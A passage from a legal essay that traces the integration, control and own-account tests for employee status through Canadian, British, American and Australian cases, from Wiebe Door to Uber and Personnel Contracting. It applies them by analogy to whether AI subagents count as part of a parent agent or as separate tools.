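MacKenna's question about what distinguishes servants from the other parts of an organization is harder to answer for subagents, because the other parts include tools. The mixer on Latimer's lorry had a company fleet number and carried only the company's concrete, so it was at least as embedded in the business as he was, but it was clearly not a servant because only people can be servants. That rule cannot separate a subagent from a software tool. The work of the conference agent's venue subagent is useful only for planning the conference, but so are the results from the search tool it uses. Task embedding alone therefore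 cannot show that the subagent is part of the conference agent rather than something the agent uses. Submission to orders cannot show this either, since a search tool also carries out commands. Ownership and risk might distinguish the venue subagent from the hotel chain's booking agent, but not from a tool that the conference agent's own side supplies.

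## Wiebe Door (1986): integration seen from the worker's side

MacKenna had said that Denning's sentence raised questions he could not answer, but the trial judge in *Wiebe Door Services Ltd. v. M.N.R.* (1986) applied the integration test to the Calgary door installers in a few lines and decided the case on it. The Federal Court of Appeal held that he should have applied the test from the worker's side, not the employer's.

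The company installed doors and repaired overhead doors, and about three-quarters of its business was repairs. It admitted that the two workers in dispute for 1979 had been its employees, but argued that twelve installers had been independent contractors in 1980 and 1981.

### The Tax Court's four tests

The Tax Court, which heard the company's first appeal, began by considering how much control the company had over the installers. They worked mostly on their own, could refuse a call and had to visit the company's premises only to pick up a door or parts. But the company assigned the jobs and guaranteed each one for a year, during which it could require the installer to fix faulty work. The judge found the evidence on control inconclusive. The guarantee seems weak evidence of control, since an independent roofer may also have to come back and fix a leak.

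The next test was ownership of tools. Each installer had his own truck and tools, while the company supplied only a cement drill when a job required one and special racks for carrying doors. This pointed to the installers being independent contractors.

The chance of profit and risk of loss did too. The company paid by the job, so an installer who worked quickly could do more jobs in a day if enough were available. One who did a job badly had to redo it and pay for the petrol and parts. The judge called the chance of profit limited, and an employee on piece rates has much the same chance. The risk of paying for one's own mistakes is better evidence of a separate business.

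The judge then turned to integration. The company installed and serviced doors, and the installers did that work. "Without the installers, the Appellant would be out of business," he wrote. He thought this decided the question in favour of a contract of service, and he dismissed the appeal. He noted that Canadian courts had followed Denning's test many times, but he did not explain why it should outweigh the two tests that favoured the company.

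### Where, when and economic dependence

He was right that the test was popular. The Supreme Court of Canada had approved it in *Co-operators Insurance Association v. Kearney* (1965), quoting the torts scholar John Fleming. Fleming thought courts were replacing the control test with "something like an 'organization' test". He suggested asking whether the alleged servant was part of the employer's organization, and whether the employer had "co-ordinational control" over where and when the work was done, rather than how.

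Fleming's second question is more precise than Denning's formula. A hospital has co-ordinational control over a surgeon because a manager can tell her which theatre to use and when. But outsiders often accept the same kind of control. The freelance vision mixer in *Hall v Lorimer*, for example, had to be in the studio when the programme was being made. For the Calgary installers, the answer is mixed, because the company's assignments determined where an installer went, but only if he took the call.

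Another reason for the test's popularity came from labour relations. Michael Bendel, a law professor writing in 1982, argued that integration into another person's business is "a very useful indicator of economic dependence". He quoted the Ontario Labour Relations Board, which had reasoned that running a business means offering goods or services to a market, and that a business is unlikely to flourish if its growth depends entirely on one customer's operations. The Board therefore would not treat a driver as an independent contractor if his livelihood was inseparable from one company. Labour arbitrators also used the test. According to WestlawNext Canada, two relied on *Kearney* and on Fleming's questions in a 1984 award.

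Bendel's argument is about the worker's dependence on the company, but the Tax Court judge had measured the company's dependence on the workers. A business can depend heavily on an outsider, as a ship depends on its pilot in Denning's example.

### The error in the Tax Court's question

The door company argued that the integration test applied only to workers with a high degree of professional skill, and so not to installers. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this argument but agreed that the Tax Court judge had erred in law. Mr Justice MacGuigan, writing for the court, said the Tax Court had used the test as a "magic formula" whose wording dictated the answer. He found the same misuse in four other decisions that the revenue authorities had cited, one of them about a Re/Max estate agency in Calgary.

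MacGuigan reasoned that when two businesses operate through each other, neither could carry on without reorganizing. A judge who asks whether the hirer could survive without the workers will therefore always answer no and conclude that the workers are integral. But this dependence may result only from what MacGuigan called the parties' "surface arrangement", which can be the same for a contractor and client as for an employee and employer.

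The company's history supports him. In 1979 the two admitted employees had no trucks, and the company had hired them as employees. In the following years it used men with their own trucks, whom it regarded as contractors. It needed people to fit and repair doors in all three years, so on the Tax Court's reasoning the work was equally integral throughout. The company's need for the work therefore does not distinguish the two admitted employees from the later installers.

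MacGuigan kept Denning's test, which he thought gave "entirely acceptable results" when a court approached it from the "persona" of the employee. He wrote that a court looking from the perspective of the larger enterprise can too easily assume that everyone who contributes to the enterprise is there purely for its convenience. A court should instead start from the installer and ask whether his work is part of the company's business or part of his own business, with the company as a customer.

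It is unclear how much of Denning's test is left after this change. Denning described how a person's work relates to the hirer's business, whereas MacGuigan's main issue is whether the worker has their own business. MacGuigan seems to have accepted this difference, since he took the worker's viewpoint from another judge's question, "whose business is it".

### Montreal Locomotive Works and the four-in-one test

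That judge was Lord Wright, and the question comes from *City of Montreal v Montreal Locomotive Works Limited and Another*, a tax dispute about a wartime factory that the Privy Council decided in October 1946. The company made military vehicles for the Canadian government, and the city wanted it to pay occupation and business taxes on the factory. The company was liable only if it was acting as an independent contractor, not as the government's agent.

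Lord Wright mentioned a suggestion that courts should sometimes use a fourfold test of control, ownership of the tools, chance of profit and risk of loss. A *Yale Law Journal* article of 1928–29 by William O. Douglas, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, had used much the same list to identify an entrepreneur. Lord Wright said that in many cases a court has to examine the whole relationship, and he did not add up four separate results. He said a court can sometimes decide the matter by asking whether a party is carrying on the business for itself or "merely for a superior".

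The government owned the land, the factory, the machinery, the materials, and the vehicles at every stage of production. It paid every expense and took every risk except that of the company's bad faith or wanton neglect. The company had very wide powers to manage the factory, subject to the government's control, and received a fee for each finished vehicle. Lord Wright regarded the fee as a reward for managing the work, not as a business profit. The undertaking was the government's throughout, so the company did not have to pay the taxes.

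He compared this with a manufacturer that makes vehicles to sell to the government. The government might lend the manufacturer money, inspect its work and even provide the materials or the factory, and the manufacturer could still be working for its own profit and at its own risk. The integration test, applied from the government's side, could not distinguish the two arrangements, because the government would need the vehicles equally in both. Control and ownership could not distinguish them with certainty either. Lord Wright relied on the combined effect of all the facts, above all on who bore the risk.

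MacGuigan therefore called this a "four-in-one test" and warned against treating it as four separate ones. He also agreed with P. S. Atiyah, who doubted in his standard book on vicarious liability that searching for a single formula still served any purpose. Atiyah thought that in many cases a court can only weigh the factors on each side, and that nobody should expect scientific accuracy. This approach is honest, but it makes results harder to predict. The Tax Court judge, after all, had also weighed several factors, and his mistake was in what he counted on one side.

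### Mrs Irving and the own-account question

MacGuigan thought the best synthesis of the earlier cases was Mr Justice Cooke's test in *Market Investigations Ltd v Minister of Social Security* (1968). Under that test, anyone who works "as a person in business on his own account" has a contract for services, and anyone else has a contract of service.

The case was about Mrs Irving, who interviewed people for a market research company. She belonged to a panel of casual interviewers and could refuse any assignment. According to *ESM7040*, HMRC's manual page on the case, an assignment usually meant two or three days' work within 10 or 14 days, and interviewers could work for other firms during that period. In 81 weeks she worked 61 full days and 8 half days, an average of less than a day a week. She received no holiday or sick pay, and both sides intended her to be a contractor.

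Cooke nevertheless held that she had a series of contracts of service, one for each assignment. The company paid her by the day and covered her expenses. It had a guide to interviewing techniques, a supervisor accompanied her on her first few assignments, and she could not send a substitute without permission. Cooke said that she had no sick pay or holidays merely because each contract was so short. A hotel that takes on an extra kitchen hand for a week will not offer them either, but the kitchen hand is almost certainly an employee.

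A judge who started from integration might have hesitated over someone who appeared so rarely. From Mrs Irving's side the answer is clearer, because there was little sign that she was running a business. Cooke listed some facts that might be signs of one:

- whether the worker provides the equipment
- whether the worker hires helpers
- how much financial risk the worker takes
- how far the worker is responsible for investment and management
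- whether the worker can profit from managing the job well

Courts must always consider control too, but it is no longer decisive. Cooke added that a person without an established business may still be a contractor, so a plumber can be in business on her own account on her first day.

This list makes the own-account question more concrete than Denning's formula. A judge can find out who paid for a truck more easily than whether work is "integral" or "accessory". But Cooke's question allows only two answers, and the charity volunteer who was a problem for Denning's test fits neither. The question works only if the court already knows that the person has agreed to work for pay. It is still the usual starting point in Britain, where HMRC's *ESM0514* describes it as going to "the heart of the matter", and Australian judges have developed a version of it.

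Looking from the worker's side doesn't fully protect against superficial arrangements either, because a company can change what a worker owns and risks as well as what it says about him. Latimer's lorry gave him an asset and a risk of loss, but he had bought it on credit from the Ready Mixed group's own finance company, and his working life had changed much less than his finances.

The Federal Court of Appeal did not decide whether the Calgary installers were employees or independent contractors, because in this kind of case it could weigh the evidence itself only if just one result was reasonable. Setting aside the Tax Court's mistaken finding on integration left findings for the company on two of the three remaining tests, which the judges considered inconclusive. They sent the 1980 and 1981 assessments back to the Tax Court to be decided by weighing all the factors.

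### Sagaz (2001): the "sales team"

The Supreme Court of Canada adopted MacGuigan's approach fifteen years later in *671122 Ontario Ltd. v. Sagaz Industries Canada Inc* (2001), a case about a bribe. For 30 years Design Dynamics had been the main supplier of synthetic sheepskin car seat covers to the retailer Canadian Tire. In June 1984 Canadian Tire dropped it in favour of Sagaz, a Florida company. Sagaz had hired a New York marketing firm, American Independent Marketing (AIM), to help it win the account. AIM's owner, Stewart Landow, had agreed to pay the head of Canadian Tire's automotive division two per cent of Sagaz's seat cover sales to the retailer.

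The trial judge accepted that Sagaz's president had not known about the bribe. He ordered Landow and AIM to pay Design about $1.8 million, plus punitive damages, but held that Sagaz owed nothing because AIM was an independent contractor.

The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed. It applied the organization test and found that Landow and AIM had worked as part of the "Sagaz sales team", so Sagaz was vicariously liable. Some evidence supported this. Landow had used Sagaz's letterhead and presented prices that others had set, and the Canadian Tire invoices named no outside sales representative. ehlaw.ca's *Supreme Court reverses Ont. C.A. ruling on liability for actions*, a law firm's note on the case, quotes the appeal judges' finding that AIM had "no independent discretion on any significant matter".

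The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It said a court asking whether a worker is integral to the employer's business can usually answer yes. Cleaning a company's premises, for example, is technically integral to keeping the business going, but the company may properly hire an outside cleaning business to do it. The Supreme Court repeated MacGuigan's point about mutual dependency and made the own-account question central.

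The facts looked different from AIM's side. It had its own offices in New York, paid its own travel costs and salespeople, and could represent other suppliers as long as they did not compete with Sagaz. It decided how much time to spend on the account and whether Landow should travel to Toronto. Because it earned a commission and paid its own expenses, it could lose money. The court concluded that Sagaz controlled what AIM did but AIM controlled how it did it, the distinction Baron Bramwell had drawn in 1858.

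The offices, staff and other clients are the most persuasive of these facts, because an employee on commission can also lose money. Canadian Tire preferred to deal directly with suppliers, which probably explains the letterhead and invoices, since it suited Sagaz to look as if it had no outside agent. Design could have replied that if Sagaz gained from presenting Landow as its own representative, it was fair for Sagaz to answer for him. The court justified vicarious liability as fair compensation, because a business should bear the risks it creates, and as deterrence, because an employer can prevent some wrongs through supervision. It thought neither reason normally applies when the worker runs a separate business.

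The case also shows that economic dependence does not always indicate employment. By 1983 Canadian Tire accounted for more than half of Design's sales, and after Design lost the account, its business declined so steeply that it sold its assets in 1988. Few of the Calgary installers can have depended more heavily on one customer. But nobody suggested that Design was Canadian Tire's employee, because it manufactured its own products and had run its own business for decades.

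### The two viewpoints applied to a subagent

From the conference agent's side, the venue subagent is clearly integral, since the conference needs a venue. But the hotel chain's booking agent is integral too, because the guests need rooms, so asking from this side has the same defect as it had in the Tax Court. From the subagent's side, the question is whether it has any undertaking of its own, meaning an activity apart from the parent's task. The venue subagent has none, since it works only on the parent's brief and any loss from a bad shortlist falls on the user. The booking agent would go on taking reservations even if the conference agent had never contacted it. Cooke's wording does not literally fit even the booking agent, because its business belongs to the hotel chain. Lord Wright's question is easier to transfer, because the answer can be someone other than the agent. The reservations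 are the hotel chain's business, and the shortlist belongs only to the conference agent's task.

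## Rutherford Food (1947): economic reality in United States law

Eight months after Lord Wright asked whose business a wartime vehicle factory was, the United States Supreme Court considered whether a crew who cut up beef for the Army had a business of their own. The case arose under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. American lawyers call the Court's approach the *economic reality test*, in which a judge looks past the contract to see whether a worker in fact depends on the hirer's business or runs a separate one.

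### The beef boners

The Supreme Court's *Rutherford Food Corp. v. McComb* (1947) concerned the Kaiser Packing Company's slaughterhouse in Kansas City, Kansas. Rutherford Food, which needed boned beef for its own Army contracts, controlled Kaiser for about a year and was also a defendant. Until 1942, one hourly employee did Kaiser's butchering, boning and order filling. To supply the Army, Kaiser then signed a contract with an experienced boner named Reed, who was to assemble a crew. Kaiser would pay by the hundredweight of boned beef, and Reed would have complete control over the other boners, who on paper were his employees.

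Reed left in February 1943. One of his crew took over the arrangement and left the following year, and two more boners succeeded him. One of them, Hooper, later signed a contract requiring him to pay rent for the boning room, but nobody ever paid any. For most of the period the men divided the money Kaiser paid them equally. Each owned a hook, a knife, a sharpener and a leather apron.

Kaiser's employees killed, skinned and dressed the cattle and moved the carcasses along an overhead rail, through two coolers and into the boning room. The rail carried the carcasses round the room, and each boner cut off a section. He put the boned meat in a barrel or passed it to a trimmer on Kaiser's payroll. Other Kaiser employees took the barrels to the dock, weighed the meat and loaded it on trucks. Kaiser did not set the boners' hours, but they had to keep up with the line, so the number of cattle slaughtered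 largely determined how long they worked. Kaiser's president walked through many times a day and complained about meat left on the bones.

The official in charge of enforcing the Act sued over unpaid overtime and missing records. The trial court thought the boners were independent contractors, partly because crews at other Kansas City plants shared their pay the same way. The appeals court disagreed. It called the slaughterhouse "an integrated economic unit" in which each man's task came "in its natural order as a contribution to the accomplishment of a common objective".

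The Supreme Court agreed that the boners' work was "a part of the integrated unit of production", but "under such circumstances that the workers performing the task were employees". Their place on the line was therefore not enough alone, and the Court also considered the circumstances of the work. The boners used Kaiser's premises and equipment, and the manager kept in close touch with the work. The boners could earn more by working efficiently, but the Court thought this was closer to piecework than to the profit of a business that depends on its owner's judgment.

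The Court also observed that the group had no organization that "could or did shift as a unit" to another slaughterhouse. The boners could move individually, and most had worked at other plants. When Reed left, the arrangement continued in Kaiser's boning room under someone else, with no material change. If Reed had owned a boning business, he would presumably have taken it with him.

### Coal unloaders and truckers

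On the same day, the Supreme Court also decided *United States v. Silk* (1947), a dispute about social security taxes. Albert Silk had a coalyard in Topeka, Kansas, where two groups of men worked. The unloaders shovelled coal from railway cars into bins for an agreed price per ton. They brought their own picks and shovels, came when they liked and could work for others. Some were drifters, but one testified that he had to work regularly to eat. The truckers delivered coal to Silk's customers in their own trucks, also at a price per ton. When an order came in, a bell rang in their building, and the man at the top of a list the truckers kept could take or refuse the job.

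The justices heard the case together with one about Greyvan Lines, which moved household furniture across 38 states. Its truckmen also owned their trucks but otherwise resembled Latimer, the concrete driver. They could haul only for Greyvan, had to paint its name on their trucks and promised to follow all its instructions. In return, they received 50 to 52 per cent of what the customer paid.

The Court thought it "quite impossible" to find a rule of thumb in the statute. It named five factors that officials and courts would find important: the degree of control, the worker's opportunities for profit or loss, the worker's investment in facilities, the permanence of the relationship, and the skill that the supposedly independent work required. The Court said that no single factor was controlling and that the list was not complete. The list resembles Lord Wright's fourfold test, with permanence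 and skill added.

The Court held that the unloaders were employees, even though they worked irregularly, because they invested only in simple tools and could gain only from the work of their hands. The truckers in both cases were "small businessmen" who owned their trucks, hired their own helpers and depended largely on their own initiative.

Integration played almost no part in this. Justice Reed, who wrote both opinions, said that the unloaders and truckers alike were "from one standpoint an integral part" of the businesses they served. Greyvan also had some trucks with drivers it admitted were employees, and it ran those trucks the same way as the owner-drivers' trucks. An employed driver's work was therefore no more embedded in Greyvan's operations than an owner-driver's, and the two differed in status because of ownership and risk.

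Three justices accepted the Court's principles but would have treated the truckers as employees too. One was William O. Douglas, whose article in the 1920s had set out an early version of the list. A fourth, Justice Rutledge, thought the truckers were borderline and would have sent that question back to the trial courts.

### What it means to depend on a business

Judges weigh skill and permanence as evidence of whether a worker depends economically on the business. The Court explained this a week after *Silk* in *Bartels v Birmingham*, a case about a band leader whom a dance hall had hired. The Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, quotes the Court's definition of employees as people who in economic reality are "dependent upon the business to which they render service". The dance hall's contract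 gave it a right of control over the band leader, but that was not enough to make him its employee.

Dependence in this sense means relying on someone else's business for the work, whether or not the worker needs the money. A retired banker who works in a bookshop for pleasure may not need her wages, but she depends on the shop for the work because she has no bookshop of her own. Design Dynamics, the seat cover supplier in *Sagaz*, badly needed Canadian Tire's orders but was still a business.

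The Labor Department's latest regulation, quoted in the National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026), describes the relevant dependence as the kind "that a typical employee has on an employer for work". A judge must already be able to recognize a typical employee to apply this definition, so MacKenna's complaint about circularity applies here too. The regulation's contrast with someone who has a separate business is more helpful, and it is very close to the own-account question.

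Congress soon rejected the Court's reading for labour relations and social security law and brought back the common-law test, in which control is central. It left the Fair Labor Standards Act alone. Under that Act, "employ" includes "to suffer or permit to work", a phrase that comes from child labour laws and covers more people than the common law does. A worker in the United States can therefore be an employee for overtime pay and a contractor for tax.

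### Important work and interlocking work

In *Rutherford* the Court called the unit of production "integrated", while in *Silk* it called the workers "integral". Work is integral if the hirer's business could not do without it, and integrated if it fits, physically and organizationally, into a process that the hirer's own people carry out. The boners' work was both, because Kaiser sold mostly boned beef and the boners cut it in the middle of Kaiser's line.

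Work can also be important without being interlocked, or interlocked without being important. Suppose a company bottles spring water and may not sell any without a monthly certificate from a chemist. The chemist's work is as important as anyone's, but she does it in her own laboratory for a dozen companies, and nobody on the bottling line has to wait for her or adjust to her hours. A man on the line ties a paper ribbon round the neck of each bottle. His work is unimportant, since the company could drop the ribbon without losing a customer. But it is interlocked, because he works at the speed of the belt between the labelling machine and the packers, who have to stop whenever he does.

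Interlocking is better evidence of employment than importance is. A business can depend heavily on an outsider, so the importance question has the defect MacGuigan found in the Tax Court's reasoning. A person who must fit in with other people's timing and materials has little room to run a business. Interlocking is still not conclusive, as the Greyvan trucks show. It can also miss people who work alone at home for one company, because they may be easy to separate from its process and still have no business of their own.

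### The Labor Department's changes of mind

The Labor Department has adopted each reading in turn. In 1949 its Wage and Hour Division drew six factors from the two 1947 cases. One was the extent to which a worker's services were "an integral part" of the employer's business. The phrase was an odd choice for separating employees from contractors, because *Silk* had applied it to both.

In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, the Department issued a rule that returned to the wording of *Rutherford*. According to the Federal Register's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024), the rule's two "core factors" were control and the opportunity for profit or loss. The three lesser factors were skill, permanence, and whether the work was part of "an integrated unit of production". The Biden administration withdrew the rule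 before it took effect, but a federal court in Texas held the withdrawal unlawful in March 2022.

The Department then replaced it with a rule that took effect in March 2024. The new rule had six factors with no fixed weights, and it adopted the importance reading. The question, as quoted in the National Law Review, is whether the worker's function is "critical, necessary, or central" to the business. This reading has some merit, because a company may be reluctant to leave its central work to people it cannot direct. But if so, the company's control over them would be better evidence than the importance of their work.

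The Department stopped applying the 2024 rule in its investigations in May 2025 and proposed a return to the 2021 approach in February 2026. On 19 November 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) announced the final rule, which rescinds the 2024 regulations and is "substantially similar" to the 2021 rule. It takes effect on 22 January 2027.

The new rule restores the interlocking reading and separates it from importance. The Department of Labor explains in its FAQ that it preferred "integrated" to "integral" partly because almost anything a business does could count as integral. The Supreme Court of Canada made much the same point with the cleaners example in *Sagaz*. The rule's examples include an editor who is part of a digital publication's production process and a freelance journalist who is not, which is almost exactly Denning's third pair. Seyfarth Shaw's *DOL Finalizes Independent Contractor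 Regulation Under The FLSA, FMLA, And MSPA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the Department's clarifications that work does not become integrated merely because it has commercial value and that where someone works is not always informative.

But integration carries little weight under the new rule. If both core factors point the same way, the Department considers it "highly unlikely" that the other three will outweigh them. The boners would probably still be employees. They could raise their earnings only by working faster or longer, which counts towards employment. The evidence on control is more mixed, since Kaiser set no hours but determined the workload and supervised the cutting. Their position on the rail, which gave the case its famous phrase, would mostly confirm what the core factors already suggested.

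The rule guides the Department's investigators but does not bind judges. As the National Law Review's *Rethinking the 1099* notes, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. States may also protect workers more strongly than federal law does, and some use a test in which integration alone can decide whether a worker is an employee.

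### Dynamex (2018) and the ABC test

The best-known example comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Dynamex Operations West v Superior Court* (2018). Dynamex, a courier company, treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it reclassified them as contractors to save money. The drivers sued under the state's wage orders, which set minimum wages and working hours. The orders use the same words, "suffer or permit", as the federal Act, but the court gave them a stricter meaning. It held that a worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all of the following:

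- **A:** the hirer does not control or direct how the worker does the work, either under the contract or in practice
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind

Part A is a version of the control test, part B is about integration, and part C is a version of the own-account question. The hirer must prove all three, so one that fails part B loses even if the worker is free from control and has a thriving business.

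In the court's examples, a shop that calls in a plumber to fix a bathroom leak passes part B because plumbing is not its business. A clothing company fails if it pays people to sew dresses at home from the company's cloth and patterns, and a bakery fails if it regularly uses outside decorators for its custom cakes.

Part B depends on whether the worker does the kind of work that the company itself offers its customers. This does not correspond exactly to either reading of "integral". Importance is not the test, because the shop may urgently need its plumber without selling plumbing. Interlocking is not the test either, because the home sewers do the company's kind of work nowhere near a production line. Part B also removes the difficulty with cleaners, whose work a company needs but does not sell. Even so, the National Law Review noted that the 2024 federal rule's "critical, necessary, or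 central" wording was closer to part B than earlier federal standards were.

The main objection to part B is that it covers people who are plainly in business for themselves. Denning's outside contributor to a newspaper could offer the next article to a rival, but publishing articles is a newspaper's usual business, so part B makes the contributor an employee, and a writer with 20 such clients could have 20 employers. When California's legislature put the ABC test into a statute in 2019, it exempted several professions, including doctors and lawyers, but limited the exemption for freelance writers to 35 submissions a year to any one publication. Some publishers stopped using Californian freelancers, and the legislature removed the limit in 2020. Voters exempted app-based drivers in the same year.

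The California court replied that wage laws protect people with little bargaining power, who need to know their status before a dispute starts. A test with many factors leaves both sides unsure of that status until a judge has weighed them, and it lets an unscrupulous company arrange the facts and undercut competitors that pay the minimum wage. Part B makes the facts harder to arrange. A company can require its drivers to buy their own lorries, as Ready Mixed did, but it cannot easily stop being a delivery company, although it may try to describe its business more narrowly.

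This is a good defence of part B as a rule about who should receive the minimum wage, but a weaker argument that everyone who fails part B is really part of the hirer's business. Some of the exemptions may be largely due to lobbying, but the one for writers suggests that the legislature also came to see the test as too broad.

### Fact-checking and formatting subagents

A parent agent writing a long report might spawn one subagent to check the facts in the finished draft and another to format its tables. The fact-checker may be vital, because an error it misses could make the report worthless. But it needs only the draft and a search tool, and the user could replace it with an outside checking service without changing anything else. The formatter's work is trivial, since few readers would mind a misaligned column. But it has to keep up with changes in the parent's notes, and the parent cannot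 take its next step until each table comes back in a layout that nobody else uses. On the importance reading, the fact-checker has the better claim to be part of the parent, while on the interlocking reading the formatter does. Interlocking is closer to task embedding and seems the better guide, because a parent can depend just as heavily on a remote agent that belongs to someone else. However, a simple script could do the formatter's job and would be equally interlocked, and the fact-checker may be easy to detach and still have no work except what its parent gives it.

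## Uber (2021) and Personnel Contracting (2022): written terms or actual practice

Within a year of each other, the UK Supreme Court and the High Court of Australia took opposite positions on how far to look past the contract to the work itself, although both decided in favour of the workers. The disagreement matters most when one side's lawyers wrote the contract and the other side could not negotiate it.

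### Uber as an intermediary

Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar drove passengers in London through Uber's app. They and other drivers claimed the minimum wage and paid holiday, and the UK Supreme Court decided their case in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021).

Uber argued that it was only an intermediary. Under its written terms, each driver ran a transport business and made a separate contract with each passenger. Uber BV, the Dutch company that owned the app, supplied the drivers with software and collected their fares. Its subsidiary Uber London took bookings as the drivers' agent. After each trip the app generated an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but Uber never sent it to the passenger.

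The drivers did have some independence. They paid for their own cars and fuel, worked when they liked and could drive for Uber's competitors. All of this would count in Uber's favour on the question of whether the drivers were in business on their own account.

Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, thought Uber's case failed even under ordinary contract law. An agent needs authority from the person it acts for, and there was no evidence that the drivers had given Uber London any. They had no written agreement with that company, and nobody showed that they had received the passengers' terms. Uber's counsel suggested that a driver appointed Uber London as his agent when he brought his documents to its office, but Leggatt thought it more natural to say that the driver was applying for a job.

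This would have been enough to dismiss the appeal, but Leggatt went on because Uber had raised the wider issue of whether a court should start with the written terms.

### Why the court did not begin with the contract

Leggatt's main argument was that Parliament created the rights to a minimum wage and paid holiday, and that they apply whatever the parties agreed. A court therefore has to interpret the statute and ask whether it was meant to protect the driver. Parliament passed these laws because employers can often dictate the terms of work. If courts began with those terms, Uber could in effect decide whether the law applied to its drivers. The statutes also void any clause meant to exclude them, and Leggatt held that this covers indirect attempts, such as a clause in which drivers accepted that Uber did not control them.

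In *Uber*, Lord Leggatt built on *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), a case about car cleaners whose contracts let them refuse work and send substitutes. In practice, the company expected them to turn up and do the cleaning themselves. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal could disregard those clauses.

Uber read *Autoclenz* more narrowly, arguing that a court may depart from written terms only if they conflict with what happened, and that its own terms did not. One of the three judges in the Court of Appeal had agreed. This was probably Uber's best argument, because a driver would carry a passenger in much the same way whether he was working for the passenger or for Uber. Leggatt replied that when the facts fit more than one legal description, the company's choice of description should not be decisive. The written terms are still evidence, but a court does not have to presume that they record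 the whole agreement.

### Five kinds of control

Leggatt then turned to how the drivers worked, and emphasized five facts.

Uber set the fares and its fee, which was 20 per cent for Aslam and Farrar. A driver could charge a passenger less, but he would bear the discount himself. Uber also dictated the terms of the contracts with drivers and passengers.

A driver chose when to log on, but Uber then limited his freedom to refuse trips. It did not tell him the destination until he had picked up the passenger. If he declined three trips in a row, the app logged him off for ten minutes, which Uber called a "penalty" in an internal document. Uber also controlled how he did the work, partly through passengers' ratings. Once a driver had done 200 trips, an average rating below 4.4 led to warnings and eventually to removal. Uber also prevented drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details,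 so a driver could not build up customers of his own.

Some of these facts are less telling than others, because a hotel booking website also has standard terms, collects payments and fixes its own fee, and Leggatt accepted that hotels on such a site run independent businesses. But a hotel sets its prices, decides what service to offer and can deal directly with a guest who wants to return. The website publishes ratings to help customers choose between hotels, while Uber used them to manage its drivers. Passengers saw the drivers as interchangeable and were loyal to Uber. In practice a driver could earn more only by working longer, much like the beef boners in *Rutherford*.

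### Workers who are not employees

The drivers were "workers", the middle category in British law. They were entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not to protection against unfair dismissal. The UK Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's finding that their working time included time spent logged on and waiting for a trip. The court left open whether the answer would change if drivers could in practice wait for a competitor's trips at the same time.

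Baroness Hale had described this middle category in *Bates van Winkelhof v Clyde & Co* (2014) as self-employed people who provide their services as part of someone else's business. The solicitor in that case, a member of a law partnership, was a worker essentially because she was an integral part of the firm's business and could not offer her services as a solicitor to anyone else.

This partly answers MacKenna, who had asked what distinguishes servants from the other people who are part and parcel of an organisation. British law now gives some of those others rights of their own, and integration helps to identify them, though not by itself. Leggatt treated control as the touchstone, and integration hardly featured in his reasons for deciding that the Uber drivers were workers.

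### The labourer from the agency

The High Court of Australia's *Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union v Personnel Contracting Pty Ltd* (2022) concerned a 22-year-old British backpacker called McCourt. He went to a labour-hire company in Perth that traded as Construct and said he would do any construction work. He owned a hard hat, boots and a high-visibility top, which had cost him less than $100. Construct gave him an agreement to sign that described him as a self-employed contractor.

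The next day Construct offered him work on a building site run by its main client, Hanssen. He took out the bins, cleaned, and moved materials, and Hanssen's supervisors told him what to do. He had no contract with Hanssen, and Construct paid him. Agency work like this also raises the question of which of two organizations a worker belongs to, but McCourt claimed that he was Construct's employee and that it had underpaid him.

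The trial judge weighed the usual factors, found them fairly evenly balanced and relied on the word "contractor" to decide the case. Three appeal judges disliked the result but felt bound to follow a 2004 decision about the same company and the same kind of agreement.

The High Court allowed McCourt's appeal. In the leading judgment, Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane and Edelman held that if the parties have put all the terms of their relationship into a written contract, the rights and duties in that contract determine the worker's status. How the parties behaved afterwards is irrelevant unless it changed those rights and duties. The rule does not apply if the contract is a sham or otherwise legally ineffective. The judges said that the British approach in *Autoclenz* was incompatible with Australian law.

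They nevertheless gave no weight to the description of McCourt as a contractor. Parties can choose their rights and duties, but a court decides what those amount to in law. Otherwise, the side with more bargaining power could use a label to escape a statute.

### Work subordinate to the employer's business

The judges thought the most useful question was whether someone's work is "so subordinate to the employer's business" that they do it as its employee rather than as part of an independent enterprise. They answered it from the contract, in which McCourt had promised to cooperate in all respects with Construct and the builder, Hanssen. He therefore had to follow Hanssen's instructions, although Construct's staff never told him how to do the work. Hanssen would have had no use for labourers who did not follow instructions, so Construct's right to make McCourt follow them was the main asset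 of its business.

Construct replied that it was "simply a finder of labour". The judges pointed out that it could fix McCourt's pay, had to pay him and could end his engagement if he disobeyed. They also quoted an American case from 1914, in which a coal company claimed its miners were independent contractors. The judges in that case had remarked that, if so, the company would not be in the coal mining business at all.

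The trial judge did not consider McCourt integrated into Construct's business and had counted this slightly against him. Construct made a similar point in the High Court, noting that McCourt did not wear its uniform or represent it in public. These facts concern whether someone visibly belongs to an organization. The High Court asked what part his work played in what the organization sold, which seems closer to what Denning meant by an integral part of the business. But subordination also depends on Construct's right to give McCourt orders, directly or through a client, so the High Court did not try to replace control with integration as Denning had.

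Justices Gageler and Gleeson reached the same result by looking at what happened on the site. They reasoned that employment is a relationship that exists in fact, and a contract only provides for it. On their view, McCourt became an employee when he started work, not when he signed the agreement, and he stopped being one during the months he was away travelling. The agreement required him to keep records of his hours and send invoices, but he did neither and Construct paid him anyway.

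### When the difference matters

Both courts refused to rely on the contract's label and ruled for the worker. Their approaches can produce different results when a contract gives rights that mean little in practice, such as the car cleaners' right to send a substitute. A British tribunal may disregard such a clause if nobody expected to use it. Under the 2022 Australian decision, the clause counts unless someone shows that it was a sham or that the parties later changed it.

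Counting unused rights, as MacKenna also did, is reasonable when someone could still use them, but less so when they were never likely to be honoured. The cleaner's substitution clause gave him nothing if the company would have sent the substitute home.

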